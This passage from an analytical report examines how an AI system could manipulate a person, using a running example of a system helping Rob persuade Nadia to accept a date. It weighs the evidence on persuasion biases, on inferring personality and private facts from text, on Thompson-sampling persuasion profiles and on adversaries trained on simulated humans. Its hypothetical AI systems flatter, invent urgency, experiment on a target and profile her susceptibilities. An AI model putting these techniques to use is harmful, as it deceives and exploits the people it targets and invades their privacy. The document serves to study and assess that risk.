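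*Reciprocity* is the feeling that one should return favours and concessions. Deceptive Design illustrates it with a British government web page that invited people to join the organ donor register. When the page asked visitors whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one, sign-ups rose from 2.3% to 3.2%. More than a million people took part across eight versions of the page, so the effect is probably real. But the visitors hadn't received anything, so the question appeals to fairness more than to a sense of debt.

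Cialdini's 1975 *door-in-the-face* experiment is a closer test. His team asked students to work with young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years, and everybody refused. The team then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the smaller request. Cialdini thought people feel they should give way because the requester seems to have done so. Researchers successfully repeated the experiment in 2021, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists. The first request presumably has to be one the target can take seriously. If Rob first proposes a month in Peru, suggesting coffee instead won't seem like much of a concession.

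The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a small request, and door-in-the-face starts with a large one. Learning about both gives an AI system little guidance on which to try with Nadia, and whichever it tries, there is a theory that would explain her saying yes.

People are more willing to agree when they like the persuader, and flattery is an easy way to be liked. Liking is related to the *halo effect*, in which, as Gulati and colleagues put it, a person's good qualities in one setting carry over to others. If Nadia bought insurance from Rob because he was funny, his charm would have distorted her judgement of the insurance. It wouldn't distort her judgement if she went on a date with him for the same reason, since she would be deciding whether she likes him. An insincere compliment, however, would give her false information about what he thinks of her.

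The studies that seem most relevant here are among the least trustworthy. Nicolas Guéguen, a French researcher, published many field experiments on touch, flowers, mimicry and courtship. Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author to earn four more expressions of concern* (2024) reported that a journal was about to attach formal warnings to four of his papers, including one on how touch affects women's responses to men and one on mimicry and seduction. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) reported the retraction of five papers, including two on touch and compliance and one on whether a woman's eye contact makes men more interested. The retraction notice cited implausible methods and a lack of ethics approval and informed consent. The web text used to train language models probably contains many more favorable summaries of these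 experiments than notices of their retraction, so an AI system could easily recommend a light touch on the arm as established science.

People also defer to authority, often sensibly, since doctors usually know more about medicine than their patients do. In one version of Stanley Milgram's famous obedience experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 people kept giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. But a text message has much less influence than a man in a laboratory coat giving orders in person. In dating, a persuader would more likely borrow expertise, for example by claiming that psychologists have found Rob and Nadia's personalities to be a perfect match.

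An invitation that uses social proof could be "Everyone can see we'd be great together. Even Priya says so." If Priya is the only person who has said anything, the honest version is "Priya thinks we'd get on. Would you like to get a coffee?"

### Timing and effort: present bias, urgency and defaults

Most people would rather have a reward now than later. That is impatience, and nothing is wrong with it. *Present bias* is an extra preference for the present that makes people change their minds as the moment approaches. *Hyperbolic discounting*, the version on Gulati and colleagues' list, is often written as

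V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is how valuable a reward seems now, A is its full value, D is the delay and k is the person's impatience. With k at 0.2 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth about 92, so the person takes the $100. Push both rewards back by 30 days and they are worth about 14.3 and 15.3, so now the person would rather wait for the $110. Someone who discounted by the same percentage for each day of delay would never switch.

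Unpleasant things also seem smaller when they are further in the future. If Nadia finds first dates tiring, she may agree to one three weeks from now that she would turn down for tonight. A system trying to get her to agree could learn to ask early. But the effort will seem greater as the day approaches, and she may cancel, or go and wish she hadn't. It would be hard to attribute any one acceptance to present bias, because she may simply be free that week.

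A deadline makes people imagine regretting a missed chance and leaves them less time to think or ask a friend. Barton and colleagues found that time limits raised intentions to buy by 0.34 on average. For experiences, the estimate was 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a fairly large one. For purchases that people care about and think hard over, the estimate was 0.63, but it comes from only nine results. A date may matter a good deal to Nadia, so it is hard to say which of these figures applies to her.

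A real deadline is useful information, and it would be unkind of Rob not to mention it. If he invents one, he is lying, and Nadia may find out when the exhibition is still open in March.

A *default* is what happens if a person does nothing, so a persuader who sets it benefits from the inertia that critics of loss aversion point to. Deceptive Design cites a 2003 comparison of organ donation across Europe. Between 4% and 28% of people counted as having consented in countries where they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and nearly 100% in countries where they counted as donors unless they objected.

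The countries differ in many other ways, but experiments have also found that defaults have large effects. When Chile's consumer agency tested cookie notices on more than 70,000 people, changing the default to no tracking raised refusals by 86 percentage points. People may not notice that they have a choice, may not bother to change the default, or may take it as a recommendation.

Defaults can produce consent that means little. The economist Richard Thaler found that hospital staff usually still ask the family of a dead patient who never opted out of organ donation, because the register doesn't show what the patient wanted. Rob might have a similar problem if he tells Nadia, "I've booked us a table for seven on Friday, shout if you can't make it." That treats her silence as a yes and makes her responsible for cancelling, so he could keep the booking and find that she doesn't come. "There's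 a table free at seven on Friday. Shall I book it for us?" proposes the same plan but leaves the decision with her.

### Social norms and emotions

Guilt, fear and loneliness are emotions rather than cognitive biases, though studies of AI manipulation often list them alongside anchoring and sunk costs. A person can feel guilty without any lapse in reasoning. If Nadia promised to help Rob move house and then forgot, she has good reason to feel guilty, and the feeling may lead her to do the right thing. Reciprocity is also more a social norm than a bias, and life would be worse if nobody returned favours.

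Some emotional appeals are manipulative even when the target has the facts right. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction between influence that bypasses reason, because the target isn't aware of it, and influence that counters reason by stirring up feelings the target is fully aware of. Anchoring usually bypasses reason. But if Rob writes that he has been crying since Nadia turned him down, she'll know exactly what she feels and may be able to say why the appeal is unfair, and she may still give in.

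Loneliness is a circumstance, not a bias or an appeal. A lonely person who accepts a date may be reasoning well about how much they want company. Taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances is closer to what El-Sayed and colleagues call exploitation, which they treat separately from persuasion.

Each of these tactics calls for a different kind of help. A second opinion on the price may protect someone from an anchor, but it won't help a person who feels guilty or has nobody else to talk to. These differences also mean that a study that finds an AI system uses "biases" may mostly have found that the system makes people feel bad.

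### When a bias is a sensible rule of thumb

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to much of the research on biases. In El-Sayed and colleagues' summary, he argues that when people face uncertainty, simple rules based on experience can lead to better decisions than long analysis. Gulati and colleagues agree that such rules sometimes do as well as complicated ones with much less effort, and mention successful uses in medicine. For example, if Nadia picks the busy restaurant over the empty one, she'll probably eat better than if she ignored the crowd.

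Some of the evidence above fits this view. People respond less, or not at all, to an anchor they know is random, probably because they normally treat a number in a conversation as a hint. Most landlords, for example, don't set rents at random. A default is often what a competent person would recommend. Hasan and colleagues note that even the decoy effect, which looks like a plain mistake, has several proposed rational explanations. Someone who hates to look wasteful may be protecting a reputation that matters more than an enjoyable ski trip.

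If Gigerenzer is right, "exploiting a bias" is often a poor description of what the persuader does wrong. The target's rule is fine, but the persuader has tampered with the evidence it relies on. Scarcity is a useful clue when the tickets really are running out, but if Rob invents a shortage, Nadia's rule gives her a bad answer. It would make more sense to ask whether the clue is true than whether she used a shortcut. The tax authority's letter passes that test because most people really do pay on time.

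But a true clue can still mislead. Rob could mention the one friend who thinks they'd get on and leave out the four who don't. Some effects are also hard to defend as good rules. Going on the worse ski trip because it cost more is odd if nobody else will ever know, and present bias leads people to make plans they later abandon.

Gigerenzer's argument may even make AI persuasion more worrying. Many rules of thumb work because the clues they rely on are hard to fake. A funny, attentive message used to be decent evidence that someone had thought about you for ten minutes, so Nadia would be reasonable to count it in Rob's favour. If a system writes the message in two seconds, it looks the same but is no longer evidence that Rob spent that time. Nothing is wrong with Nadia's reasoning, but she can't easily correct for this unless someone tells her that a system wrote the message.

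The table lists the main findings. Honest people also mention deadlines and give compliments, so a warning sign is only a reason to slow down and check.

| Bias or norm | Mechanism | Strength of evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Rare things seem more valuable | Moderate: 0.31 on intentions to buy, mostly for hypothetical scarcity | A shortage the target can't check |
| Anchoring | An early number pulls later estimates | Strong: 0.825, but weaker for random numbers | An extreme figure at the start |
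| Decoy | A worse option flatters a similar one | Robust in the laboratory, about 1% or nothing in two real markets | An option nobody would want |
| Sunk cost | Past investment encourages more | Moderate for money (0.50), mixed for time and effort | Reminders of how much the target has already put in |
| Commitment, foot-in-the-door | A small yes leads to a bigger one | Large in the original experiment, generally smaller since | Requests that keep growing |
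| Social proof | Other people's choices serve as a guide | A gain of 1.3 to 5.1 points in one large trial | "Everyone" with no names |
| Reciprocity | Favours and concessions create a sense of debt | Door-in-the-face replicated in 2021 | An unrequested favour, then a request |
| Liking, flattery | Warmth spreads to unrelated judgements | Courtship experiments on touch retracted or in doubt | Praise just before a request |
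| Authority | People defer to experts | Strong for orders given in person, unclear for messages | Expertise the target can't verify |
| Present bias | Distant costs look small | Untested for invitations | Pressure to agree now to something far off |
| Urgency | Fear of regret, less time to think | 0.34 on average, uncertain for experiences | A deadline with no reason behind it |
| Defaults | Doing nothing counts as agreement | Very large for forms and cookie notices | A plan the target has to cancel |

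## Inferring a person's susceptibilities from what they write and choose

Rob's system can't tell from a list of biases which of them would work on Nadia. Suppose it infers from her messages that she is anxious, and so advises Rob to mention what she'd miss on Friday. That advice depends on three claims: Nadia really is anxious, anxious people respond more to warnings about loss, and this message is more likely to get a yes than the one Rob would have sent anyway. Researchers have often tested whether language models can infer a trait, but they have much less evidence on whether a trait predicts susceptibility to a particular bias. Only trials of personalised messages can show whether acting on the guess changes the outcome.

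A *persuasion profile* is a record of how strongly each kind of appeal is likely to affect one person. Before anyone has tried an appeal on Nadia, a system can fill in her profile only from questionnaires, text she has written, and choices she has made.

### Questionnaires

Most personality research uses the *Big Five* traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a standard 50-item questionnaire, with ten items for each trait, and lists its known weaknesses: people give answers that make them look good, they get tired, and their scores can't show how they behave in different settings. Researchers still judge other methods against people's own answers. So when a study reports that a model inferred someone's personality correctly, it means the model matched that person's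 description of themselves.

Rob's system doesn't have Nadia's answers. A dating platform might, if it gave her a questionnaire when she joined. Rob could also fill one in on her behalf. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024), Facebook friends rated 68 people on a ten-item questionnaire, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the people's own. Rob has met Nadia only twice, so his answers would probably match hers less closely.

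### Text and profiles

Language models do about as well as those friends. When Peters and Matz gave Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, neither of them trained for the task, the models' estimates correlated with people's own scores at 0.29 to 0.33. Newer models and more text didn't help much. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* describes a test of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of Facebook posts. Even after the researchers averaged the estimates across both models and both years and corrected for errors in the questionnaire, the correlations ran from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. Neuroticism, which had the lowest correlation, is the trait that Rob's system has attributed to Nadia.

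Results are better when people talk freely about themselves. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used daily video diaries and recordings of people saying whatever was on their mind. Seven commercial models scored the text for personality, and their scores matched people's own ratings at least as well as ratings by friends and family usually do. The average of all seven matched best. In its press release *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the University of Michigan gives the sample as just over 160 people and acknowledges that the study didn't collect ratings from their friends or family, so the comparison is with earlier research on other people.

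Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, got much weaker results from interviews about stressful experiences. Across 518 interviews with complete questionnaires, no correlation between a model's scores and the questionnaire scores exceeded 0.27 for any of the four models tested. When the models sorted people into low, moderate and high on each trait, their ratings matched the questionnaires barely more often than chance. Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Zhu and colleagues used a questionnaire with only two items per trait, which is a rough measure, and they didn't average the models' scores. Two of the models were also small ones that OpenAI released in 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may do better.

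The same team then tried *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of a task. For *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), they trained GPT-4.1 mini on four fifths of the interviews and tested it on the rest, about 100 people. In the best run, the correlation was 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. These correlations are high, but the interviews came from five groups, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and most of the questions were specific to the group. The model may have partly learned to recognise a firefighter and guess a typical firefighter's score. Rob couldn't do this kind of training, but a dating platform could if it held both the questionnaires and the messages of thousands of members.

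The amount of text matters too. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier version of the interview study, tested shortened transcripts. With the first 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06, which is close to useless. With 1,000 words, they reached 0.22. Nadia's texts to Rob might total 100 words, and a message like "haha yes, Thursday's mad though" reveals less about personality than a minute of someone describing their divorce.

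Rob can't easily tell when his system has too little evidence. An article on the research news site 360info reports that a model often assigned high confidence to personality estimates made from too little text. When Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini three times on the same transcripts, its scores hardly changed, although they were mostly wrong. So if Rob's system mislabels Nadia as anxious, running it again will probably give the same label.

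A system that conducts the conversation itself can ask questions that help it assess the other person's personality. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews an earlier experiment in which people chatted with a bot that then estimated their personality. The average correlation was about 0.45 when the researchers had set the bot up to assess personality, and lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant. A system that writes to Nadia in Rob's name could slip in such questions, while one that only advises Rob would have to get him to ask them.

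### Private facts

Models are better at inferring some facts about people than at inferring personality. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or similar details, and asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. Its *F1 scores*, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong labels and missed cases, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, well above those of simpler methods. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

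The mistakes follow a pattern that the averages don't show. Llama took half of the women for men and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It associated technical topics with men, fluent English with Americans and current interests with young people. A high score is also easier to get when one group is much larger. Of 212 Indian participants who shared extra data, 174 were men, so a program that labelled everybody a man would have been right 82% of the time.

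The study used people's own conversations with ChatGPT, so it covers cases where the user is the target. It is of little use for Nadia's case, because Rob's system can't see her chat history. The system may well have Rob's chat history, and 34.5% of the messages in Zaman and Garimella's data contained personal information. It could therefore end up with a much better profile of Rob than of Nadia, the person he wants to persuade.

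People also hide things. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reviewed its research on influence in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). The review includes a guessing game in which one player, the "detective", tries to work out a fact about the other, who may lie about it. AISI collected 5,060 conversations across 35 models and counts inference among the abilities it has demonstrated in AI systems.

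The game resembles Rob's case more than old Facebook posts do, because Nadia, like a player, can choose what to reveal. If Rob's system asks whether she is seeing anyone, she may not want to answer. But that question has a definite answer, of the kind a game's organisers can check. Nadia may not know how strongly she responds to guilt, so a system can't get her to reveal it through clever questioning. A player who can lie also presumably knows there is something to protect, whereas Nadia may think she is just chatting.

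### Estimating lambda from choices

Past choices are the most direct evidence of a bias, but only some of them can be used to measure loss aversion. To estimate lambda, the loss-aversion coefficient, researchers need *mixed gambles*, which set a possible gain against a possible loss. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) points out that choices involving only gains or only losses can't identify lambda. With only gains, lambda never enters the formula, and with only losses, it multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

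*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) estimates lambda with a method that anyone can do by hand. It tests language models, but the arithmetic is the same for people. Suppose somebody offers Nadia a series of coin tosses. Each would win her $6 on heads, and the loss on tails gets larger each time. She accepts the toss that could lose her $4 and refuses the one that could lose her $5. If value rises in a straight line, accepting the $4 toss means her lambda is below 6/4, or 1.5, and refusing the $5 toss means it is above 6/5, or 1.2. The method takes the midpoint, 1.35.

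One different answer would change Nadia's estimate considerably. If she had also accepted the $5 toss and stopped at $6, it would be 1.10. If she had stopped at $4, it would be 1.75. A list with more closely spaced gambles would narrow these gaps, and a more careful method would account for the bend in the value curve. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions, includes lottery questions used to estimate the bend separately for gains and losses before calculating lambda.

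More questions don't help if people answer them inconsistently. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) reports an experiment with two such lists, in which 27.5% of people switched between accepting and refusing more than once on the first list and 28.8% on the second. Someone who refuses to risk $5 but accepts a risk of $6 for the same prize has no single switching point, so this method can't give them a lambda. The researchers dropped anyone without a usable answer on either list, but Rob's system has to work with whatever answers Nadia gives.

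Lambda also varies with mood and subject. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) cites an experiment in which fear unrelated to the gamble raised people's lambda. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that loss aversion differs between money and goods, and depends on how noticeable the reference point is. A lambda measured on money or goods may therefore not apply to an evening with Rob. Even for the same kind of gamble, Chapman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between measurements taken six months apart.

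Everyday chat is far worse evidence than any of this. Suppose Nadia mentions that she turned down a job in Leeds because she'd have had to give up her flat. This looks like a mixed choice, with a job to gain and a flat to lose. In the formula, her refusal means that her lambda is greater than the value of the job divided by the value of the flat. If the job was worth twice as much to her as the flat, her lambda is above 2, which makes her strongly loss-averse. If it was worth half as much, her lambda is above 0.5, which is true of many people, including many who are loss-tolerant. The system doesn't know either value. She may also have stayed out of inertia, because moving is a nuisance, or because her mother is ill and she didn't feel like telling Rob.

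### Models trained on human choices

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 13,102 choice problems and tested it on 1,462 others. A typical problem offers a choice between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. In one version of the training, the model wrote out its reasoning and then predicted what percentage of people would take each option. The closer its prediction was to the real percentage, the higher its score.

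The model's typical error on the new problems was about 12 percentage points. Two other training methods did about equally well. The best earlier neural network had an error of about 11 points, and a version of prospect theory with neural networks added had about 14. Training also made the model refer more to cognitive biases in its reasoning, although it learned this from people's choices rather than psychology lessons.

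All of these predictions are about groups. A correct prediction that 70% of people will take a gamble would be useful to somebody designing one offer for a large audience, but it doesn't tell Rob whether Nadia is in the 70% or the 30%. To predict what one person will do, a system needs that person's own choices. *Twin-2K-500* asked each participant hundreds of questions to collect those choices, with the aim of simulating individuals.

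### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Many of these correlations are around 0.3, which psychologists consider respectable. It is less impressive as a guide to one person. Suppose a system sorts people into those above and those below the median on some trait. If the inferred trait and the true one are both normally distributed and have a correlation of r, the share of people it puts in the correct half is

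1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.3, that is about 60%. A coin would get 50%.

| Source of the estimate | Correlation | Share in the correct half |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 words of an interview, most traits | below 0.06 | under 52% |
| First 1,000 words, best trait | 0.22 | 57% |
| A Facebook friend's rating, average trait | 0.30 | 60% |
| A fine-tuned model, best trait and best run | 0.72 | 75% |

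Many of the errors involve people near the median, for whom a mistake may not matter much. But at r = 0.3, even someone two standard deviations above the average, higher than about 98% of people, would be placed in the correct half only 74% of the time.

Suppose the trait a system infers does determine which message works. Half of the targets respond better to a loss frame and half to a gain frame, and the wrong frame does as much harm as the right one does good. A system that is right 60% of the time chooses the right frame for 60 people in every hundred and the wrong one for 40, so its net benefit is a fifth of what it would get from knowing everyone's trait exactly. If the wrong frame does more harm than the right one does good, perhaps because it comes across as pushy, the system could easily do worse than if it sent everyone the same plain invitation.

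### Whether the trait predicts the bias

That calculation assumed that the trait determines which message works, but there is little evidence for this. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (2024) cites research on how people judge credibility, in which older and more educated readers were generally more discerning about online articles, and men rated websites and messages as more credible than women did. If age matters, a system like the one Zaman and Garimella tested would have trouble using it, because that system failed to identify anyone over 45.

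Reasoning ability may matter as well. In an experiment described by the MIT Media Lab, an AI system gave people deceptive explanations of why news headlines were true or false. Explanations that had no logical connection to the headline changed people's beliefs less, which the researchers take as a sign that better reasoning could protect people. That is plausible, but the finding is about differences between explanations, and doesn't show that people who reason well resisted more than others. Both pieces of research are also about judging information, so they may not apply to Nadia's decision about whether to go out on Friday.

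The evidence is worse for the biases that Rob's system might use. Measurements of how easily a person is anchored are too noisy to trust, so it is hard to find out which traits go with being easily anchored. Findings conflict on whether older people are more loss-averse. Lambda, which measures a person's loss aversion, is the best-studied individual measure of these biases. But the large studies of it involved no persuasive messages, so they can't show who is more easily persuaded by a loss frame.

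Even under fairly generous assumptions, estimating a trait from a person's text reveals very little about their susceptibility to a bias. Suppose the system's estimate has a correlation of 0.3 with the real trait, which in turn has a correlation of 0.3 with susceptibility. If the text reveals nothing else about susceptibility, the estimate's correlation with it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The system would then correctly place people in the more or less susceptible half about 53% of the time.

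A manipulator often doesn't need to infer personality traits. If Nadia writes that she has just been through a break-up and dreads the weekends, it's clear without estimating her neuroticism that a message about lonely Saturdays might work on her. People often volunteer facts like these, and language models are good at picking them out. Rob could also use the fact without exploiting it, by picking a quieter place or waiting a month.

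## Learning by trial which appeals work on one person

Rob's system could test appeals on Nadia instead of guessing at her personality. It sends one kind of appeal, records whether she responds, and adjusts its estimate of how well that kind works on her. Over time, these estimates fill in her persuasion profile. The system doesn't need an explanation of why an appeal works, so it doesn't matter whether Nadia is anxious or just likes having a deadline.

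### How much people differ

Profiling is useful only if people respond differently to the same appeal. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion*, asked 179 students to rate science fiction novels online. Each book came with a reason the site had supposedly picked it. Some reasons appealed to consensus, such as how many copies had sold. Others appealed to authority or scarcity, and a few were neutral, for comparison.

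Consensus and authority both raised the ratings on average, but the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41% of the students. Kaptein and Eckles expect that figure to be too high, because each student saw only two books with each kind of appeal and may have been in an odd mood that day. Consensus had a significantly negative effect on 13%. Some students who responded badly to authority responded well to consensus, so they weren't just harder to persuade in general.

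A second experiment with 70 students ran over three sessions, about a week apart. The differences between people persisted, so passing moods are unlikely to explain them. But every book in this experiment carried an appeal, so the results can't confirm that a badly chosen appeal is worse than none.

Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of these differences. A system would probably learn more about how Nadia responds to scarcity by observing her response than by estimating how neurotic she is. But a student's opinion of a book they haven't read is very different from a decision to go on a date, and both experiments targeted the person using the site, not someone that person wanted to persuade.

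### What a system needs

Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, write that a system learning this way has to recognise the same person each time, make one request in several ways, and measure whether each attempt worked. They imagine a building where a camera recognises approaching visitors, a screen gives each of them a reason to use the revolving door instead of the sliding one, and the camera records which door they take.

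Rob's system easily meets the first two requirements, because it deals only with Nadia and a language model can phrase an invitation in dozens of ways. Measuring success is harder. Kaptein and van Halteren give the example of a digital coach that tells someone to run for 30 minutes, who then runs for 20 minutes, 14 hours later. The coach may have caused the run, or the weather may have improved. If Nadia replies two days later to a message about the last ticket, and asks only about parking, it isn't obvious how the system should score her reply.

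A profile describes which kinds of appeal work on a person, regardless of what the person is being asked to do. Kaptein and van Halteren think this makes it useful for predicting responses in other contexts. A shop that learned how Nadia responds to scarcity could, in principle, pass her profile to a dating platform. It is unclear how well the profile would transfer, since someone who rushes to buy the last pair of boots may be put off by the same pressure from a potential date.

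### Updating the estimate

Suppose a dating platform has found that 20% of people accept an invitation that mentions a deadline. Before Rob's system has sent Nadia anything, 20% is its best estimate for her too. The system also has to track how uncertain that estimate is. It can do this with a *Beta distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible success rate between 0 and 100%.

A Beta distribution has two parameters, which work much like counts of successes and failures. Beta(2, 8) has an average of 2/10, or 20%, and carries about as much weight as ten earlier messages. The system adds Nadia's results to these counts. If she responds well to one of two messages, Beta(2, 8) becomes Beta(3, 9), and the estimate rises to 3/12, or 25%.

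The general formula is

estimate = (k + Mμ) / (n + M)

where n is the number of messages the person has received, k is the number that worked, μ is the rate for other people, and M is the number of messages that the information about other people counts for. In Nadia's case, this is (1 + 10 × 0.2) / (2 + 10).

Nadia's own success rate is 50%, but it raised the estimate by only five percentage points. The adjustment is deliberately small because Kaptein and van Halteren draw on a statistical result showing that a weighted average of one person's results and everyone else's gives a better estimate than the person's results alone.

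The estimate depends heavily on M. With the same two messages, it would be 40% if M were 1 and about 21% if M were 100. A larger M makes sense when people respond more alike. Under Beta(2, 8), people's individual rates have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Nadia's two messages change the estimate for her, but its standard deviation is still about 12 points, so the system is no more certain than before.

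### Choosing what to try next

If the system always sends the appeal with the highest estimate, one lucky result might make it favor a weaker appeal for a long time. If a deadline happened to work once, the system might keep sending deadlines and never learn that Nadia responds better to a plain question.

*Thompson sampling* is a common way to avoid this. The system draws a random success rate from each appeal's Beta distribution, where likely rates come up more often than unlikely ones, and sends the appeal with the highest rate. An appeal with few tries has a wide range of plausible rates, so it sometimes draws the highest one and is tried again. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow and the system sends the better appeal almost every time.

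Suppose the deadline appeal is now at Beta(3, 9), and flattery, which the system hasn't tried on Nadia, is at Beta(2, 8). With Thompson sampling, the system would choose the deadline appeal about 63% of the time and flattery about 37%.

Some of the messages Nadia receives are therefore experiments. The system sometimes flatters her even though it estimates that another appeal is more likely to work, because her response will improve its profile of her. A friend helping Rob with his texts would be unlikely to do that.

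### A trial with 1,129 people

Kaptein and van Halteren tested this method on customers of a commercial fitness service. The customers wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Anyone who hadn't done so for three days got an email reminder, and another after six days. A reminder counted as a success if the person connected the monitor within 24 hours of opening the email.

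The researchers wrote two short paragraphs for each of three appeals, which were scarcity, authority and consensus. They randomly assigned customers to four groups. The first group got the standard reminder with no added appeal. The second always got the authority appeal, which 80 people had rated the most motivating in a pretest. The third got a random mixture of appeals, and the fourth got the appeals that Thompson sampling chose for each person.

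| Reminders | Success rate | Customers who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Authority | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random mixture | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Adapted to each person | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest success rate, and the appeal people had rated most motivating had the lowest, but the differences in success rate and dropout were not statistically significant.

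The case for adapting the reminders comes from a more detailed analysis. Reminders became less effective as a person received more of them, and the estimated decline was slowest in the adaptive group. It was significantly slower than with the standard reminder or the authority appeal alone, but not significantly slower than with the random mixture (p = 0.13). Much of the benefit may have come from variety, which doesn't require a profile. The statistical model also fit better when each appeal's effect could vary from person to person, in line with what Kaptein and Eckles found.

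Another problem is that the analysis included only customers who had received at least three reminders. After two failed reminders, the service sent no more until the person uploaded data again, so the analysis left out anyone who ignored the first two and never uploaded data again. If some kinds of reminder lost more of these people than others, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

The system also had little data to learn from, because customers received an average of only about nine reminders. With four kinds of message to compare, it could try each kind only two or three times per person. The starting estimates helped little because they ranged from 39% to 52%, well above the rates seen in the trial. Kaptein and van Halteren gave each estimate only as much weight as about one and a half messages.

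Other work on persuasion profiles is more positive. Kaptein (2011), in *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, reported that an online shop made more money with a system that used these profiles than with one that didn't. Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, describe three field deployments of personalised systems. In the fitness trial and the shop, businesses used the system on their own customers. The fitness customers had also signed up for help becoming more active, which makes a reminder much more welcome than an unrequested invitation.

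### How many messages it takes

Suppose Nadia would respond well to 20% of messages that use one appeal and 30% of messages that use another. This is a large difference, since the second appeal is half as effective again. Researchers usually plan an experiment so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. By those standards, the number of messages needed for each appeal is about

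(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² = 290

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates. Rob's system would need to send Nadia 580 messages in total. At one a day, that would take about 19 months, and she would probably stop reading them before the end.

A persuader needs less proof than a scientist, though. Rob's system only has to choose the better appeal more than half the time. The table shows the results if it tries both appeals equally often, then keeps whichever worked more often, choosing at random if they tie.

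| Tries of each appeal | Chance of keeping the better one | Expected success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 64% | 26.4% |
| 50 | 88% | 28.8% |
| 290 | over 99% | 30.0% |

Ten messages to Nadia would improve the system's later success rate by about 1.4 percentage points, which Rob would be very unlikely to notice. He also needs only one success. The experiment ends if Nadia agrees to the date after the third message, or if she blocks him after the fourth.

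These figures are probably optimistic because they are based on a fixed success rate for each appeal. In the fitness trial, reminders became less effective with repetition. Nadia will judge a fifth message partly by the four before it, and she may well notice that Rob sounds like a different person each time.

The system could collect more data by scoring how quickly Nadia replies or how much she writes, as well as whether she says yes. But a long reply doesn't necessarily mean the appeal worked, since she may be explaining why she's busy until June.

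So the system has to rely mostly on what it knows about other people. This gives a dating platform a big advantage over Rob's private assistant, because the platform can learn from thousands of members and use Nadia's replies only for small corrections. If people like her respond differently from other members, the platform could start from their results instead.

Different groups sometimes respond to appeals in much the same way. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The average effects were small, whichever party the viewers supported and whether an advertisement attacked or promoted a candidate. Kaptein and Eckles found large differences between individuals, but both results can be right because Coppock and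 colleagues compared groups. If the same is true of invitations, the responses of people in Nadia's group would reveal little about her in particular, and she can't supply enough data herself.

### Practising on a model of people

A system can also build a simulated person from other people's data and practise on it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this in three steps in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

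1. They collected choices from people doing a simple task under ordinary conditions. A *recurrent neural network*, a program that keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, learned from this data to predict each person's next choice.
2. They used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the *adversary*, on this simulated person. The adversary controlled the rewards or the images in the task and earned a higher score when the simulated person did what the researchers had chosen as the goal. It could practise for hundreds of thousands of steps, which would be impractical with real people.
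3. They tested the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the network followed each person's choices and updated its running summary, and the adversary used that summary to decide what to do next.

The researchers didn't retrain the network on each new person. It had learned how people react from earlier participants, and it used the new person's choices only to predict their next reaction. This lets the method work despite the shortage of data about any one target.

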